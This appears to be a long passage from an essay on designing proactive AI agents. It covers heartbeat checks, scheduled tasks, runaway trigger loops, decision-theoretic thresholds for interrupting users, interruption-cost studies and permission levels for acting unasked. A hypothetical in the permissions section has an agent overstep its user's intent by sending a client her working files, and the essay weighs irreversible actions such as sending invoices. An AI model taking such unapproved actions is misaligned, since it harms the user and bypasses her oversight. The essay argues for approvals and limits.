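OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents a self-check that runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The program sends the model a standard prompt to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, and not repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model must reply "HEARTBEAT_OK." The program removes that phrase from the start or end of the reply and drops the rest if it is 300 characters or fewer, so a longer reply can still disturb the user even when nothing needs attention.

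Ordinary code determines whether to call the model. OpenClaw postpones the check while certain other work is in progress and skips it outside any active hours the user has set. Tasks in the checklist can have their own intervals, and OpenClaw skips the check if no task is due. It stores the time of each task's last run, so the intervals survive a normal restart, and updates that time only after a run has completed.

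OpenClaw also skips the check if the checklist file exists but is effectively empty. If the file is missing, the check still runs and the model decides what to do. Someone who deletes the file to stop the checks will instead get the most open-ended version of them.

The check normally runs in the user's main conversation, so the model can see what the user has been discussing. OpenClaw estimates that sending the full history uses about 100,000 tokens per check, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 checks a day, the totals are 4.8 million and at most 240,000 tokens. But a fresh session lacks the context that made a self-check preferable to a schedule. Limiting checks to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. reduces them to 26 a day and keeps the context. New users also have to choose where results go, because by default OpenClaw runs the check but sends no message to any outside channel.

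### Claude Code's scheduled tasks

Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (April 14, 2026) announced routines, which Anthropic now calls scheduled tasks. A routine is a saved prompt with access to chosen code repositories and outside services. It can start on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool calls the routine when errors pass a threshold. The agent then compares the alert with recent code changes and drafts a fix for the engineer on duty.

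Every GitHub event opens a new session instead of waiting for a single worker, so two updates to the same pull request produce two independent runs. Independent runs are less risky for code than for invoices because each run works on its own copy of the repository and a person can compare the results before merging them. Both runs might still post the same complaint about the same line.

The product also limits how often tasks run. It rejects schedules that repeat more than once an hour. A run set for exactly nine o'clock can start several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests a time such as 9:07. GitHub events have hourly caps for each task and each account. Once a task reaches its cap, the product drops further events until the cap resets. A developer can attach several triggers to one task, and it seems wise to add a nightly run that looks for changes missed because of dropped events.

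### When an agent triggers itself

An agent's output can trigger its next run. One of Anthropic's example tasks copies each change merged into a software library to a matching library in another programming language. Suppose a team adds a second task that copies changes in the other direction. Each copied change, once merged, then triggers the opposite task. A good model should detect that the change is already there and stop, but if it makes a small improvement each time and merges are automatic, the two tasks can keep triggering each other. Requiring a person to approve every merge would break the loop.

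A loop grows if each run creates more than one new trigger on average. Suppose four runs in five create one new trigger and the fifth creates two, for an average of 1.2. After 20 rounds, a single original event has grown to about 38 runs per round (1.2 to the power of 20) and about 225 runs in total. At 20,000 tokens each, those runs use about 4.5 million tokens. If a round takes five minutes, this takes less than two hours.

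If each run triggers an average of 0.8 new runs, one event leads to about five runs in total before the activity dies out. If the average is exactly 1, the activity continues without growing, as when two email agents thank each other for every message. That loop may be harder to find than a growing one because the activity graph stays flat.

Database researchers in the early 1990s could check some sets of rules for endless loops before running them, because each rule had a fixed action. A language model chooses its actions during the run, so the builder has to enforce limits while the agent is working.

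The usual limits are on rate, depth and budget. A rate limit caps the number of runs per hour, as Anthropic's does. The cap applies in a real emergency as well as in a loop, and Chase points out that event-driven agents may get thousands of events at a time. With a depth limit, each event carries a count of the runs that led to it, and the program doesn't start another run once the count reaches, say, three. This doesn't affect unrelated events, but the count is lost if the agent emails another company and gets an automatic reply.

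A budget limit stops the agent after it has used a set amount of tokens or money. Anthropic's scheduled tasks count toward the user's subscription limit, but if an organization has turned on extra paid usage, tasks continue past that limit, so the subscription limit alone won't stop an agent stuck in a loop.

Anthropic's tasks act through the user's own GitHub account, so a filter meant to ignore events the agent caused can't rely on the author's name. The name of the branch (a separate line of changes in a repository) is a better clue, because the agent's branches begin with "claude/" unless the prompt directs it elsewhere.

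### Using idle time to prepare

An agent with no event to handle could prepare for what its user will need next. *Models of Continual Computation* (Horvitz, 1997) studied how a computer should use the time between problems. *Thinking Ahead* (1999) also considered when a computer should divert effort from its current problem to prepare for a future one. *Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) gives the fullest account.

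Suppose problem *i* has probability *pᵢ* of coming up next and takes time *tᵢ* to solve, and the computer has already spent idle time *sᵢ* on it. The expected wait is then the sum over all problems of *pᵢ*(*tᵢ* − *sᵢ*). Each idle minute spent on problem *i* shortens the expected wait by *pᵢ* minutes. The computer therefore minimizes the expected wait by solving the most probable problem first, then the next most probable, however long each one takes.

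Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ines will next ask for a tax summary, which takes 20 minutes, and a 30% chance that she will ask for a one-minute reply to a client. If the agent has ten idle minutes, spending them all on the summary saves 6 minutes of expected waiting, while finishing the reply first and spending the other nine on the summary saves 5.7. The order reverses if each minute of delay matters three times as much for the reply, because Horvitz's rule then multiplies each probability by how much a minute's delay matters. Without that weighting, the agent needs to know only which request is more likely, not the exact probabilities.

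Horvitz had in mind computers that were already on and idle. An agent that runs on a rented model costs almost nothing while idle, but its owner pays for every token it uses to prepare. Horvitz's rule still gives the order in which to prepare things, but the owner also has to decide whether preparing them is worth the money.

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested having a language model prepare before a question arrives. They separated the background facts in grade-school and competition math problems from the questions. The model first read the facts, drew inferences that might be useful and rewrote the background to include them. Another call to the model then answered the question from the rewritten version. Answering took about one-fifth as many tokens as it did without preparation, for the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the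 grade-school problems and 18% on the competition problems.

Preparation also uses tokens, so it is most worthwhile when several questions share it. Lin and colleagues calculated that it cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5 when ten questions shared the same background. They assumed that a token produced while the user waits costs ten times as much as one produced beforehand, so someone who pays the same price for both would save less or might even lose money. Preparation helped more when the question was easier to predict from the background. On the grade-school problems, however, the model did slightly better without the prepared notes when it could use many tokens on its answer, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.

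In those experiments the model already had the background and only had to guess the question. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tackles the harder problem of predicting what a user will need later in a conversation. After each exchange, its system, ProAct, lists likely needs and scores them for relevance, missing knowledge, added value and timeliness. It researches those that score high enough, then sends the result immediately, saves it for a later reply, or stores it without telling the user. If someone schedules a project review, for example, ProAct might collect the project's open risks before anyone asks.

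Hu and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant in 200 scenarios with a simulated user:

- The version that did no idle-time work took an average of 8.11 turns to cover everything the user had to know.
- A version that did background research without predicting needs took 8.04 turns and used 69,800 extra tokens per scenario.
- The full system took 6.91 turns, 14.8% fewer than the version without idle-time work, and used 111,800 extra tokens.

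With the full system, users also had to ask something in 11.7% fewer turns. Nearly all the benefit came from predicting what to research, as Horvitz's rule would suggest. But the system used more than 90,000 tokens for each turn it saved. In a smaller test on 50 scenarios, a larger search budget let the system anticipate more needs, but the savings in turns and questions leveled off.

The test also somewhat favors the system, because the simulated user skips any question the assistant has already answered. A real user might overlook the answer or resent having to read it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that prepared material can backfire if it competes with the answer the user asked for.

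People may be fairly tolerant of an agent's preparatory work if it doesn't interrupt them. Oh and colleagues asked 30 participants about hypothetical situations in which an agent offered help. Participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent worked during an inactive period, even if they would have to correct the result.

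## Deciding whether to act, ask, wait or say nothing

An agent that has noticed something, or prepared something overnight, still has to decide whether to bring it up. Horvitz worked out a rule for this decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut analyzed each message the user opened to estimate the probability that the user would want to make an appointment, and it could open the calendar with the details filled in.

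### The threshold for acting

The user either wants the help or doesn't, and the agent either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the help, the average values of the two options are:

- acting: *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- not acting: *p* × *u*(don't act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(don't act, unwanted)

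The threshold is the value of *p*, the probability that help is wanted, at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. Let *B* be the gain from wanted help, *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(don't act, wanted), and let *C* be the loss from unwanted help, *u*(don't act, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted). The expected utility of acting exceeds that of not acting by *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, so the agent should act when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *B*).

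Suppose a reminder about the unsent invoice would save Ines, the illustrator, ten minutes if she wants it and waste two if she doesn't. The agent should remind her if the probability that she wants it is above 2/12, or about 17%, so it should sometimes speak up even when she probably doesn't want the reminder. If she is concentrating on a drawing and an unwanted reminder would waste fifteen minutes, the threshold rises to 15/25, or 60%.

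The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so a designer who can't estimate either in minutes can instead ask users how many useless interruptions they would accept for one useful one. If the answer is five, the threshold is one in six, again about 17%. LookOut let its users enter utilities or set the thresholds themselves.

The threshold should also change during the day. Horvitz points out that it rises when the user is deeply focused on another task, because unwanted help is then more disruptive, and falls when the screen is larger, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of it. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without wanted help then does more harm.

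### When the user seldom needs help

Most moments in a working day call for no help, so even a fairly accurate agent can be wrong most of the times it speaks. Suppose an agent judges 100 moments a day and the user needs help in 5 of them. The agent recognizes 90% of the moments when the user needs help (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 90% of the others (its specificity). On average, it raises 4.5 correct alerts a day and 9.5 false alarms from the other 95 moments, so only about 32% of its alerts are correct.

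When an unwanted reminder wastes two minutes, the threshold is 17%. The agent should speak because 32% is above that, and Ines gains 26 minutes a day overall (4.5 × 10 − 9.5 × 2). While she is concentrating, a false alarm wastes fifteen minutes and the threshold rises to 60%, so the agent should stay silent. If it spoke anyway, she would lose about 98 minutes a day.

A more sensitive detector would barely help, because catching all 5 moments instead of 4.5 raises the share of correct alerts to only 34%. To reach 60%, the agent would have to cut its false alarms from 9.5 a day to 3, which requires a specificity of about 97%. A builder whose users complain about interruptions should therefore first improve how well the agent recognizes moments when nothing is needed.

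The 32% is an average over all alerts, however, and some are better founded than others. An agent that gives a probability for each case, instead of a yes or no, can still interrupt Ines about the few cases above 60% while she is concentrating.

Those probabilities have to reflect how rarely the user needs help. Horvitz trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The share in a real inbox may be far smaller, and a classifier trained on an even mix will overestimate the user's interest unless someone adjusts its output. If only 5% of messages concern appointments, a score of 80% corresponds to a true probability of about 17%.

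### Asking first

LookOut could also ask the user. An animated character would appear, offer to make the appointment and listen for an answer such as "sure" or "go away." It waited longer when the user was more likely to want the service. If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Asking usually does less harm than a wrong action but helps less than a right one, since the user has to stop and answer. Suppose the agent could send the invoice itself. This saves Ines ten minutes if she wants it sent. If she doesn't, she loses thirty minutes withdrawing it and apologizing to the publisher. Answering a question takes her one minute either way. An agent that can't ask should send the invoice whenever *p* is above 75%. One that can ask should stay silent below 10%, ask between 10% and about 97%, and send without asking only above that. Being able to ask therefore makes the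 agent speak up more often and act alone less often.

The expected value of information, which is how much better the user can expect to do once the agent knows the answer, gives the same result. At a probability of 60%, an agent that can't ask should do nothing, because sending the invoice would lose six minutes on average. An agent that can ask sends it only if Ines says yes, which saves six minutes on average. The question takes one minute, so it is worth asking. At 99%, an answer would improve the expected result by only 0.3 minutes, which is less than the time the question takes.

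A question has no value as information if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. Tang and colleagues prove this for their general model, although they allow that such a question may still be polite or help the relationship. For example, if an agent asks "Would you like me to keep an eye on your invoices?" but will do so regardless, the answer has no value as information.

How much a question disrupts someone also depends on when it comes. In the invoice example, if Ines loses 7.5 minutes or more to the interruption, asking is never the best option, whatever the value of *p*. By this calculation, the agent should then send the invoice without asking whenever *p* is above 75%, simply because she is busy. Few people would want their accounts run this way. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating permission as a strict requirement instead of one more factor to weigh.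 An agent without permission to send invoices can't send one, however large the expected gain, though it may ask for permission. They also exclude any action whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a set limit, even if its expected outcome is good.

### Choosing among four actions

Bui and Evangelopoulos extend Horvitz's comparison to the four actions open to their Level 3 coding agent: notify, question, draft or stay silent. The agent should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

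E[*U*(*o*; *θ*)] − Cost(*s*, *a*; *θ*)

Here *o* is the result of the action, *U* is how useful that result is to the developer, and E is the average over the possible results. The variable *s* is the developer's current situation, and *θ* is what the agent has learned about this particular developer. The second term is how disruptive the interruption is.

The table applies the formula to the invoice, assuming a 60% chance that Ines wants it sent. The figures are invented and given in minutes. An interruption takes one minute of her time if she is resting and twelve if she is concentrating. The draft doesn't interrupt her because it waits in a folder until she looks there.

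| Action | Expected benefit | Net value while resting | Net value while concentrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify her that the invoice is unsent | 3 | 2 | −9 |
| Ask whether to send it | 6 | 5 | −6 |
| Leave a corrected invoice and covering email in a folder | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best action changes from asking to drafting even though the invoice is the same. If the chance that she wanted it sent fell to 5%, saying nothing would be best in both columns, because she would probably delete even a draft.

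The formula also counts the time a user loses when a welcome reminder breaks their concentration. The earlier example left this out because Horvitz's *C* is the loss from help the user did not want. If any reminder set Ines back fifteen minutes and a wanted one saved her ten, no probability would be high enough to justify reminding her. The 60% threshold is right only if *B* is the time saved minus the time lost to the interruption.

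Bui and Evangelopoulos propose using signals such as typing pace, idle time, running tests, the calendar and how often the developer has recently dismissed a message to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. They report no experiment with the formula, so a builder still has to work out what values to use in it.

### Waiting for a better moment

An agent that stays silent now can still speak later, so Tang and colleagues include in the value of silence anything useful the agent could still do later.

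Suppose the agent estimates a 32% chance that Ines wants a reminder. She is concentrating, but she will probably stop for coffee within half an hour. A reminder now would save her ten minutes if she wants it and waste fifteen if she doesn't. At the break, it would save nine or waste two. Speaking now would therefore lose her seven minutes on average, while waiting for the break would save her about one and a half. Waiting can be better even when speaking now would be worthwhile. If the agent were 90% sure she wanted the reminder, speaking now would save 7.5 minutes on average and waiting would save 7.9.

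The agent may also learn something in the meantime, for instance that Ines has sent the invoice herself. But the break may not come, or the help may lose its value. *FLUID* (2026), a paper on guiding people through practical tasks, gives each piece of help a window that opens when the user stops speaking or first shows a need, and closes when the help is no longer useful. A warning about a pan left on the stove has a window of minutes, while a reminder about an invoice may have one of several weeks.

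People already interrupt each other in roughly this way. In *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design* (Edwards, Gould and colleagues, 2021), participants interrupted someone busy with a complex task. They interrupted sooner when the matter was urgent, and often used cues from the task to choose the moment. Some warned the person first, but most rarely did.

LookOut also waited before offering help, but only for seconds. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then leveled off. LookOut used this curve to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading, and it could fit a separate curve to each user.

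In hypothetical situations posed by Oh and colleagues, people favored waiting even when immediate help would not have competed for computing power or threatened a deadline, because they wanted to keep their attention on what they were doing. Language-model agents seem to be poor at waiting, since those that Oh and colleagues tested in simulation were particularly weak at deferring work that competed with the user's own.

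### Measuring what an interruption costs

All of these calculations need a figure for the time lost to an interruption, and researchers have tried several ways of estimating it. Software can't see how hard someone is concentrating, so *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, which Horvitz and colleagues published in the same year as the threshold rule, assigns a loss to each state of attention and averages the losses, weighted by probability. For example, an unwanted reminder might lose Ines fifteen minutes if she is concentrating and two if she is resting. If the agent is 70% sure that she is concentrating and otherwise thinks she is resting, the expected loss is 11.1 minutes. With a benefit of ten minutes, the threshold is 53%.

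A later system used the same approach for phone calls. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, Horvitz and colleagues trained one model to predict from a person's activity and calendar whether they could be interrupted, and another to predict whether they would attend the meetings on their calendar. The system combined the two predictions to calculate how disruptive a call would be. The survey also describes work by Rosenthal and colleagues, who asked phone users how disruptive they found interruptions in different situations. Some didn't mind being disturbed at work and others minded a lot, so an average across users may suit few of them.

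On phones, researchers looked for breakpoints, the moments when a person has finished one activity and not yet begun another. Okoshi and colleagues (2015) held notifications back until a breakpoint to reduce the mental effort they caused. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite this work as evidence that badly timed notifications can do more harm than good. Breakpoint detection can improve a notification's timing, but it can't show whether the notification is worth sending, because it doesn't require any information about the notification's content or value.

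*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) reports a field study in which a program on office computers logged how users left and resumed their work as emails and instant messages arrived. *Notifications and Awareness* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010), a later two-week field study, also examined what users did without email notifications. Withholding an alert may itself disrupt work if people who expect a message keep stopping to check for it. One study that Bui and Evangelopoulos cite, covering 4,910 tasks by 17 software developers, found that developers' self-interruptions can be more disruptive than external ones.

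Ma, Huang and Leach, in *Breaking the Flow* (2024), measured how interruptions affect programming in a laboratory. Twenty computer science students wrote, read and reviewed code while messages popped up on the screen and people walked in with questions. The students didn't know that the interruptions were part of the experiment. A pop-up that appeared to come from the researcher in charge added about 164 seconds to the time students took on a code-reading problem. They report no such effect for an advertisement or a routine reminder. Interruptions more than doubled the time spent on the easiest problem, adding 230 seconds, but added only 24 seconds to the hardest, an increase that could easily be chance.

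Heart-rate measurements from a wristband suggested that the students were less stressed after someone walked in, but they rated those visits 1.4 points more stressful than the pop-ups on a five-point scale. A designer who included stress when estimating the harm of an interruption would therefore get opposite results from the two measures. All these figures are imprecise because the study had only twenty students in one laboratory.

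Bui and Evangelopoulos give much longer recovery times: 10 to 15 minutes for developers interrupted while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture and security. They cite a paper titled *Breaking the Flow*, with Meyer as first author. Ma and colleagues wrote a paper with that title, but it contains no such recovery times. The choice of figure matters when setting a threshold. For help that saves ten minutes, the threshold is about 22% if an interruption takes up 164 seconds and 86% if it takes up an hour.

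An agent may also be able to reduce the disruption an interruption causes, instead of just estimating it. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. In a laboratory test, programmers given automatic reminders of what they had been doing were twice as successful at completing their tasks as those who had only notes. An agent that must interrupt could first record what the user is doing and show it to them afterward.

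### Randomizing the moment

Designers of phone programs that encourage healthy behavior can test more directly when prompts work, by sending them at random. Suppose a walking program can send a prompt at five fixed times a day. Each time, it randomly either sends one or doesn't, then counts the steps the person takes in the next half hour. Because the choice is random, the difference in steps between times with and without a prompt shows the prompt's effect. The designers can also compare this effect between mornings and evenings, or workdays and weekends, and change the schedule accordingly.

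The method depends on a quick measurement that reliably reflects the real goal. An's survey of intervention timing, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, argues that mobile health has such measurements and general-purpose assistants don't. Half an hour after the agent mentions an invoice, no measurement can show whether Ines is better off. She may have sent the invoice but lost the idea for her drawing. An also argues that without an accepted measure, researchers have no sound basis for training an agent's timing. The survey proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interruptions. In a trial on 131.5 hours of labeled time, its scoring could distinguish between the comparison strategies.

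An also claims that the research has split into two literatures that hardly cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, interruptibility researchers carefully modeled the downsides of interrupting people, but had no software that could do much at a well-chosen moment. Agent researchers from 2024 to 2026 have capable software, but they tend to rediscover one downside per paper, such as false alarms, mental load, offense to other people or computing time. An's claim seems more accurate for the measurements than for the theory. Bui and Evangelopoulos, Tang and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues all start from Horvitz's 1999 paper, but using the formulas in the first two still requires the kind of numbers the older studies collected.

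### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule compares *p* with a threshold, so it works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that the user wants help in about 70% of the cases to which the agent assigns 70%. If the true share is 40%, the agent will still speak in these cases when Ines is concentrating and the threshold is 60%, and she will lose an average of five minutes each time.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how much this matters. Their agent estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept an offer. It speaks when the probability of acceptance is at least

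*C*/(*C* + *p*(need) × *B*)

where *C* is the cost of a false alarm and *B* the cost of missing a chance to help. With the earlier values of two and ten minutes, the threshold is 17% if the need is certain, 29% if it is even odds, and 67% if it is only 10% likely. This is close to Horvitz's rule, but Fu and colleagues derived it from research on classification errors and don't cite the 1999 paper, which supports An's complaint.

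The first test compared three ways of setting the threshold on a small language model with uncalibrated probabilities. Each was scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the agent finds most of the cases that call for help and makes few needless offers. A fixed cut-off of 50% scored 80.7, and a threshold that adjusts for need scored 70.3. A threshold based on the two costs alone scored 46.8, because it kept the agent silent in more than 60% of the cases where it should have spoken. The more principled rules did worse, probably because the numbers they relied on were wrong.

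After Fu and colleagues trained the model to estimate both probabilities, a final calibration step reduced the share of unwanted offers from 25.2% to 22.9%. This step uses cases with known answers to find one number that makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme. The gain was modest because training had already produced most of the improvement. Three language models supplied the judgments of what users would want, and their judgments matched people's in 89% of the cases checked.

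The agent can also reason for longer before it decides. In another test, Fu and colleagues let the model reason at length only when its first estimate fell within 10 percentage points of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. This raised the score from 83.1 to 88.2, slightly higher than when it reasoned at length about every case. Like asking the user a question, extra reasoning is worthwhile only when it might change the decision, but it doesn't interrupt the user.

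Calibrated probabilities don't help if the penalties for missed opportunities and false alarms are out of date. Fu and colleagues keep both penalties fixed and acknowledge that the real harms change. A missed opportunity does more harm as a deadline approaches, and a false alarm does less when the user is visibly stuck. A builder could at least use different penalties for these two situations, even without a way to track the changes continuously.

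### Costs to other people

Horvitz's utilities measure what an outcome is worth to the user. An agent's actions may also take up the time of colleagues, clients and strangers, and an agent whose decision rule ignores their time will speak too readily.

An agent that speaks in a group chat draws the attention of several people at once, as *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out. If a message takes *D* minutes of other people's time in total, whether or not the user wants it, the threshold becomes (*C* + *D*)/(*C* + *B*). Suppose one member of a group of eight might want help worth ten minutes, and each of the other seven would spend two minutes reading the message. *D* is then 14 and the threshold is 133%, so the agent should never post the message to the group. If the agent sends the message privately to that one person, the threshold is 17% again. The calculation would be different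 for a correction that all eight needed to hear.

An agent can make its interruptions less disruptive by asking the group for permission to speak. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice agent for meetings that either spoke at once or first raised a virtual hand. With the raised hand, participants' average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, and for "did not interrupt others" from 3.83 to 4.57. They rated the timing of the two versions about the same. Every group tried the raised-hand version second, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the agent.

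Outside a meeting, the other people may have no way to respond. Ines can change her assistant's settings if it sends publishers too many reminders, but a publisher who gets three polite emails about one invoice can't. Ines may never learn that the emails were annoying, except perhaps by getting less work. In practice, the builder will have to make the rule account for the effect on people like the publisher.

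### Learning only from the offers that were made

An agent can improve its estimates from the user's responses, but it gets a response only when it offers help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. The agent can learn from Ines refusing a useless suggestion, but if it stays silent, it doesn't find out whether she would have welcomed help.

As a result, underestimates of the user's interest last longer than overestimates. If the agent overestimates her interest in insurance, she turns down a few suggestions and the estimate falls. But if it underestimates her interest in tax deadlines, it never mentions them, so it gets no feedback to correct the estimate. An agent that learns this way can make fewer offers over time and miss much of what its user needs, yet still have a high acceptance rate.

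Users may also accept offers they don't need. The Lumière researchers saw volunteers drop their work to follow wrong advice. In one of the tests by Fu and colleagues, 62.5% of the agent's offers were unwanted when it relied only on the probability of acceptance, compared with 22.9% when it also took need into account. They attribute the higher rate to people's readiness to accept helpful but badly timed suggestions.

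Statistical weighting can partly correct this problem. In training, Fu and colleagues weight each response by one divided by the probability that the agent would have made the offer. If an agent makes offers in 80% of suitable cases in the morning but only 10% in the evening, each morning response counts as 1.25 and each evening response as 10, so the few evening responses also represent the cases where the agent made no offer. The method fails when the probability is zero, because there are no responses to weight.

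The agent would then have to make some offers that its rule advises against, perhaps in one in twenty such cases, randomly chosen, and record that probability. Tang and colleagues consider such experiments appropriate only where they are ethical and safe. An unneeded reminder about a tax deadline would probably qualify, but an unrequested payment would not.

Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest a method that doesn't interrupt anyone. The agent logs the messages it considered but withheld, and people later judge whether it should have sent them, based on what was known at the time. The user is the natural judge for a personal assistant. Ines could review a short weekly list of things her assistant decided not to mention and mark the ones she would have wanted to hear about.

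## Setting what the agent may read and do unasked

When an illustrator tells her agent to "send the publisher the invoice," she knows which invoice she means, what it says and who will get it, and she is still at her desk if the agent gets it wrong. A standing instruction authorizes much more. If she tells the agent in January to deal with routine client emails, and forty arrive each working day, the instruction will cover about 10,000 emails by the end of the year, only a few of which she can have had in mind when she wrote it.

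In June a client asks for the layered working files of a drawing. Clients often ask for files, so the agent could reasonably treat this as routine and send them. But Ines sells finished pictures and never hands over working files, because anyone with them can alter her drawings. She didn't think to mention this in January, and by the time she finds out about the request, the client has the files.

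Consent also goes out of date. Ines may hire a bookkeeper in April, and the January instruction will still apply to emails that the bookkeeper now answers. If the instruction expired after, say, three months, she would at least have to read it again.

Permissions are easier to set by kind of action than by situation. Ines's agent can handle email only in the ways its tools allow, such as reading a message, drafting a reply, sending it or deleting it. She can list these actions in advance, but not the emails she will get.

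### Prepare, suggest or execute

Oh and colleagues distinguish three intervention depths, meaning how far an agent goes without being asked. An agent that *prepares* gathers or organizes material but neither presents it nor changes anything. An agent that *suggests* presents its help for the user to review. An agent that *executes* acts without further confirmation. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* contrasts an AI that finds a better deal on an internet bill with one that signs the user up with the new provider. Finding the deal is suggesting if the AI shows it to the user and preparing if it doesn't, while signing the user up is executing.

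Oh and colleagues would set the depth by the user's stated preferences, past delegation and apparent trust in the agent, all of which can differ from task to task. A developer might let an agent edit test code freely but want to review any change to the application itself. If the agent makes several mistakes and the developer starts reviewing the test edits too, the agent should take that as a sign of reduced trust. The agent should also distinguish what the user has explicitly delegated from what it has inferred about the user's attitude.

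These criteria concern the user's wishes. A builder also has to consider what happens if the agent is wrong, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* offers a short test for that. An action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Putting the two together gives a procedure that a builder can go through for each kind of action:

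1. Could the user undo the action completely, without anyone else's help? If not, the agent should only suggest it.
2. How much could a mistake cost? Above a limit the user has set, the agent should only suggest.
3. Would anyone else receive, lose or learn something? If so, the agent should only suggest.
4. Has the user explicitly delegated this kind of action? If so, the agent may execute it despite the first three answers, within whatever limits the user gave. If the user has recently been correcting the agent's work, it should go back down a level.

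If an action passes the first three questions, the agent can execute it unless the user objects. For the unsent invoice, the procedure gives these results:

| Step | If the agent gets it wrong | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the contract, the job list and the draft | It has wasted some tokens | Prepare |
| Save a corrected copy next to the old draft | Ines deletes the copy | Prepare |
| Overwrite the old draft | Ines restores it, if the accounting program keeps old versions | Execute if it does, otherwise suggest |
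| Email the invoice to the publisher | The publisher has a wrong bill and Ines has to apologize | Suggest, until Ines delegates it |
| Change the bank account on the invoice | The fee goes to the wrong account | Suggest |

There seems to be little reason for Ines to delegate the last step as well. Bank details rarely change, so she would save almost no time, and one mistake could lose her the whole fee.

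For someone who sends few invoices, a narrow explicit permission, such as "send invoices under €500 to clients who have paid me before," makes more sense than letting the agent send unasked after enough approvals. With the figures used earlier, the agent should send an invoice without asking only if the probability that Ines wants it sent is at least 97%. If she has approved *n* invoices in a row without a correction, we can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. She would therefore have to approve about 90 invoices in a row, which takes nearly two years at four a month. The calculation also assumes that she read each invoice before approving it.

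An approval should also apply to a specific action. Ines needs to see the recipient, the amount and the attachment before she approves, and the agent should ask again if it changes any of them afterward.

### How OpenAI divides the work of a dot

When OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, one of its examples was almost the same as Ines's case. An early tester's dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester had approved (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*).

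A dot looks for such openings by reading the user's connected apps in the background, which OpenAI calls "proactive research." This research uses read-only tools that can't send messages, alter the connected apps or control a browser, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Any resulting action goes through separate checks. Purchases require the user's approval, and users have to change their passwords themselves. Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations, according to Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026).

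OpenAI's *Introducing dots* separates "access and permissions", which determine which accounts a dot can reach, from "action review and approvals", which determine what it may do there. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for when a dot may act, and a separate check before it acts. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

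ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps, which OpenAI documents separately from dots, show what choices of this kind look like in practice. There are up to four levels:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets minor changes through. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
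- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts for everything the app supports.

The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer the last level, so a user who wants it has to grant it to a particular app or account. Settings can also differ between two accounts in the same app. For example, Ines could let the agent take low-risk actions in her private mailbox but only read the one she uses for clients.

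These levels don't exactly match the three depths. Preparing and suggesting both need only read access, so no setting on the list would let an agent research quietly but stop it from reporting everything it finds. A user tired of suggestions would have to ask the agent for fewer.

Website logins are harder to limit. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots have been able to sign in to websites through a password manager since December 2. A connected app can give an agent read-only permission, but an ordinary website login usually lets the agent do whatever the account's owner can do. On those sites, only the approvals and the separate check limit what the agent does.

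In a company, the person whose data an agent reads may not be the person who gave permission. Teams can build shared "workspace agents" in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's security overview for these agents, when someone runs one from the messaging service Slack, it generally uses connections that belong to the agent or that its builder set up, because Slack can't pause the run for each person to log in. A colleague in the channel may therefore be able to get information through access that somebody else set up.

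### Read-only access still collects data

An agent that only reads can't send a wrong invoice. But to notice that an invoice is missing, it has to read a lot of mail that has nothing to do with invoices. Suppose an editor at the publisher writes to Ines, apologizing for a late reply and mentioning a course of chemotherapy. Ines has agreed to let an agent read her mail, but the editor hasn't and probably doesn't know that the agent exists.

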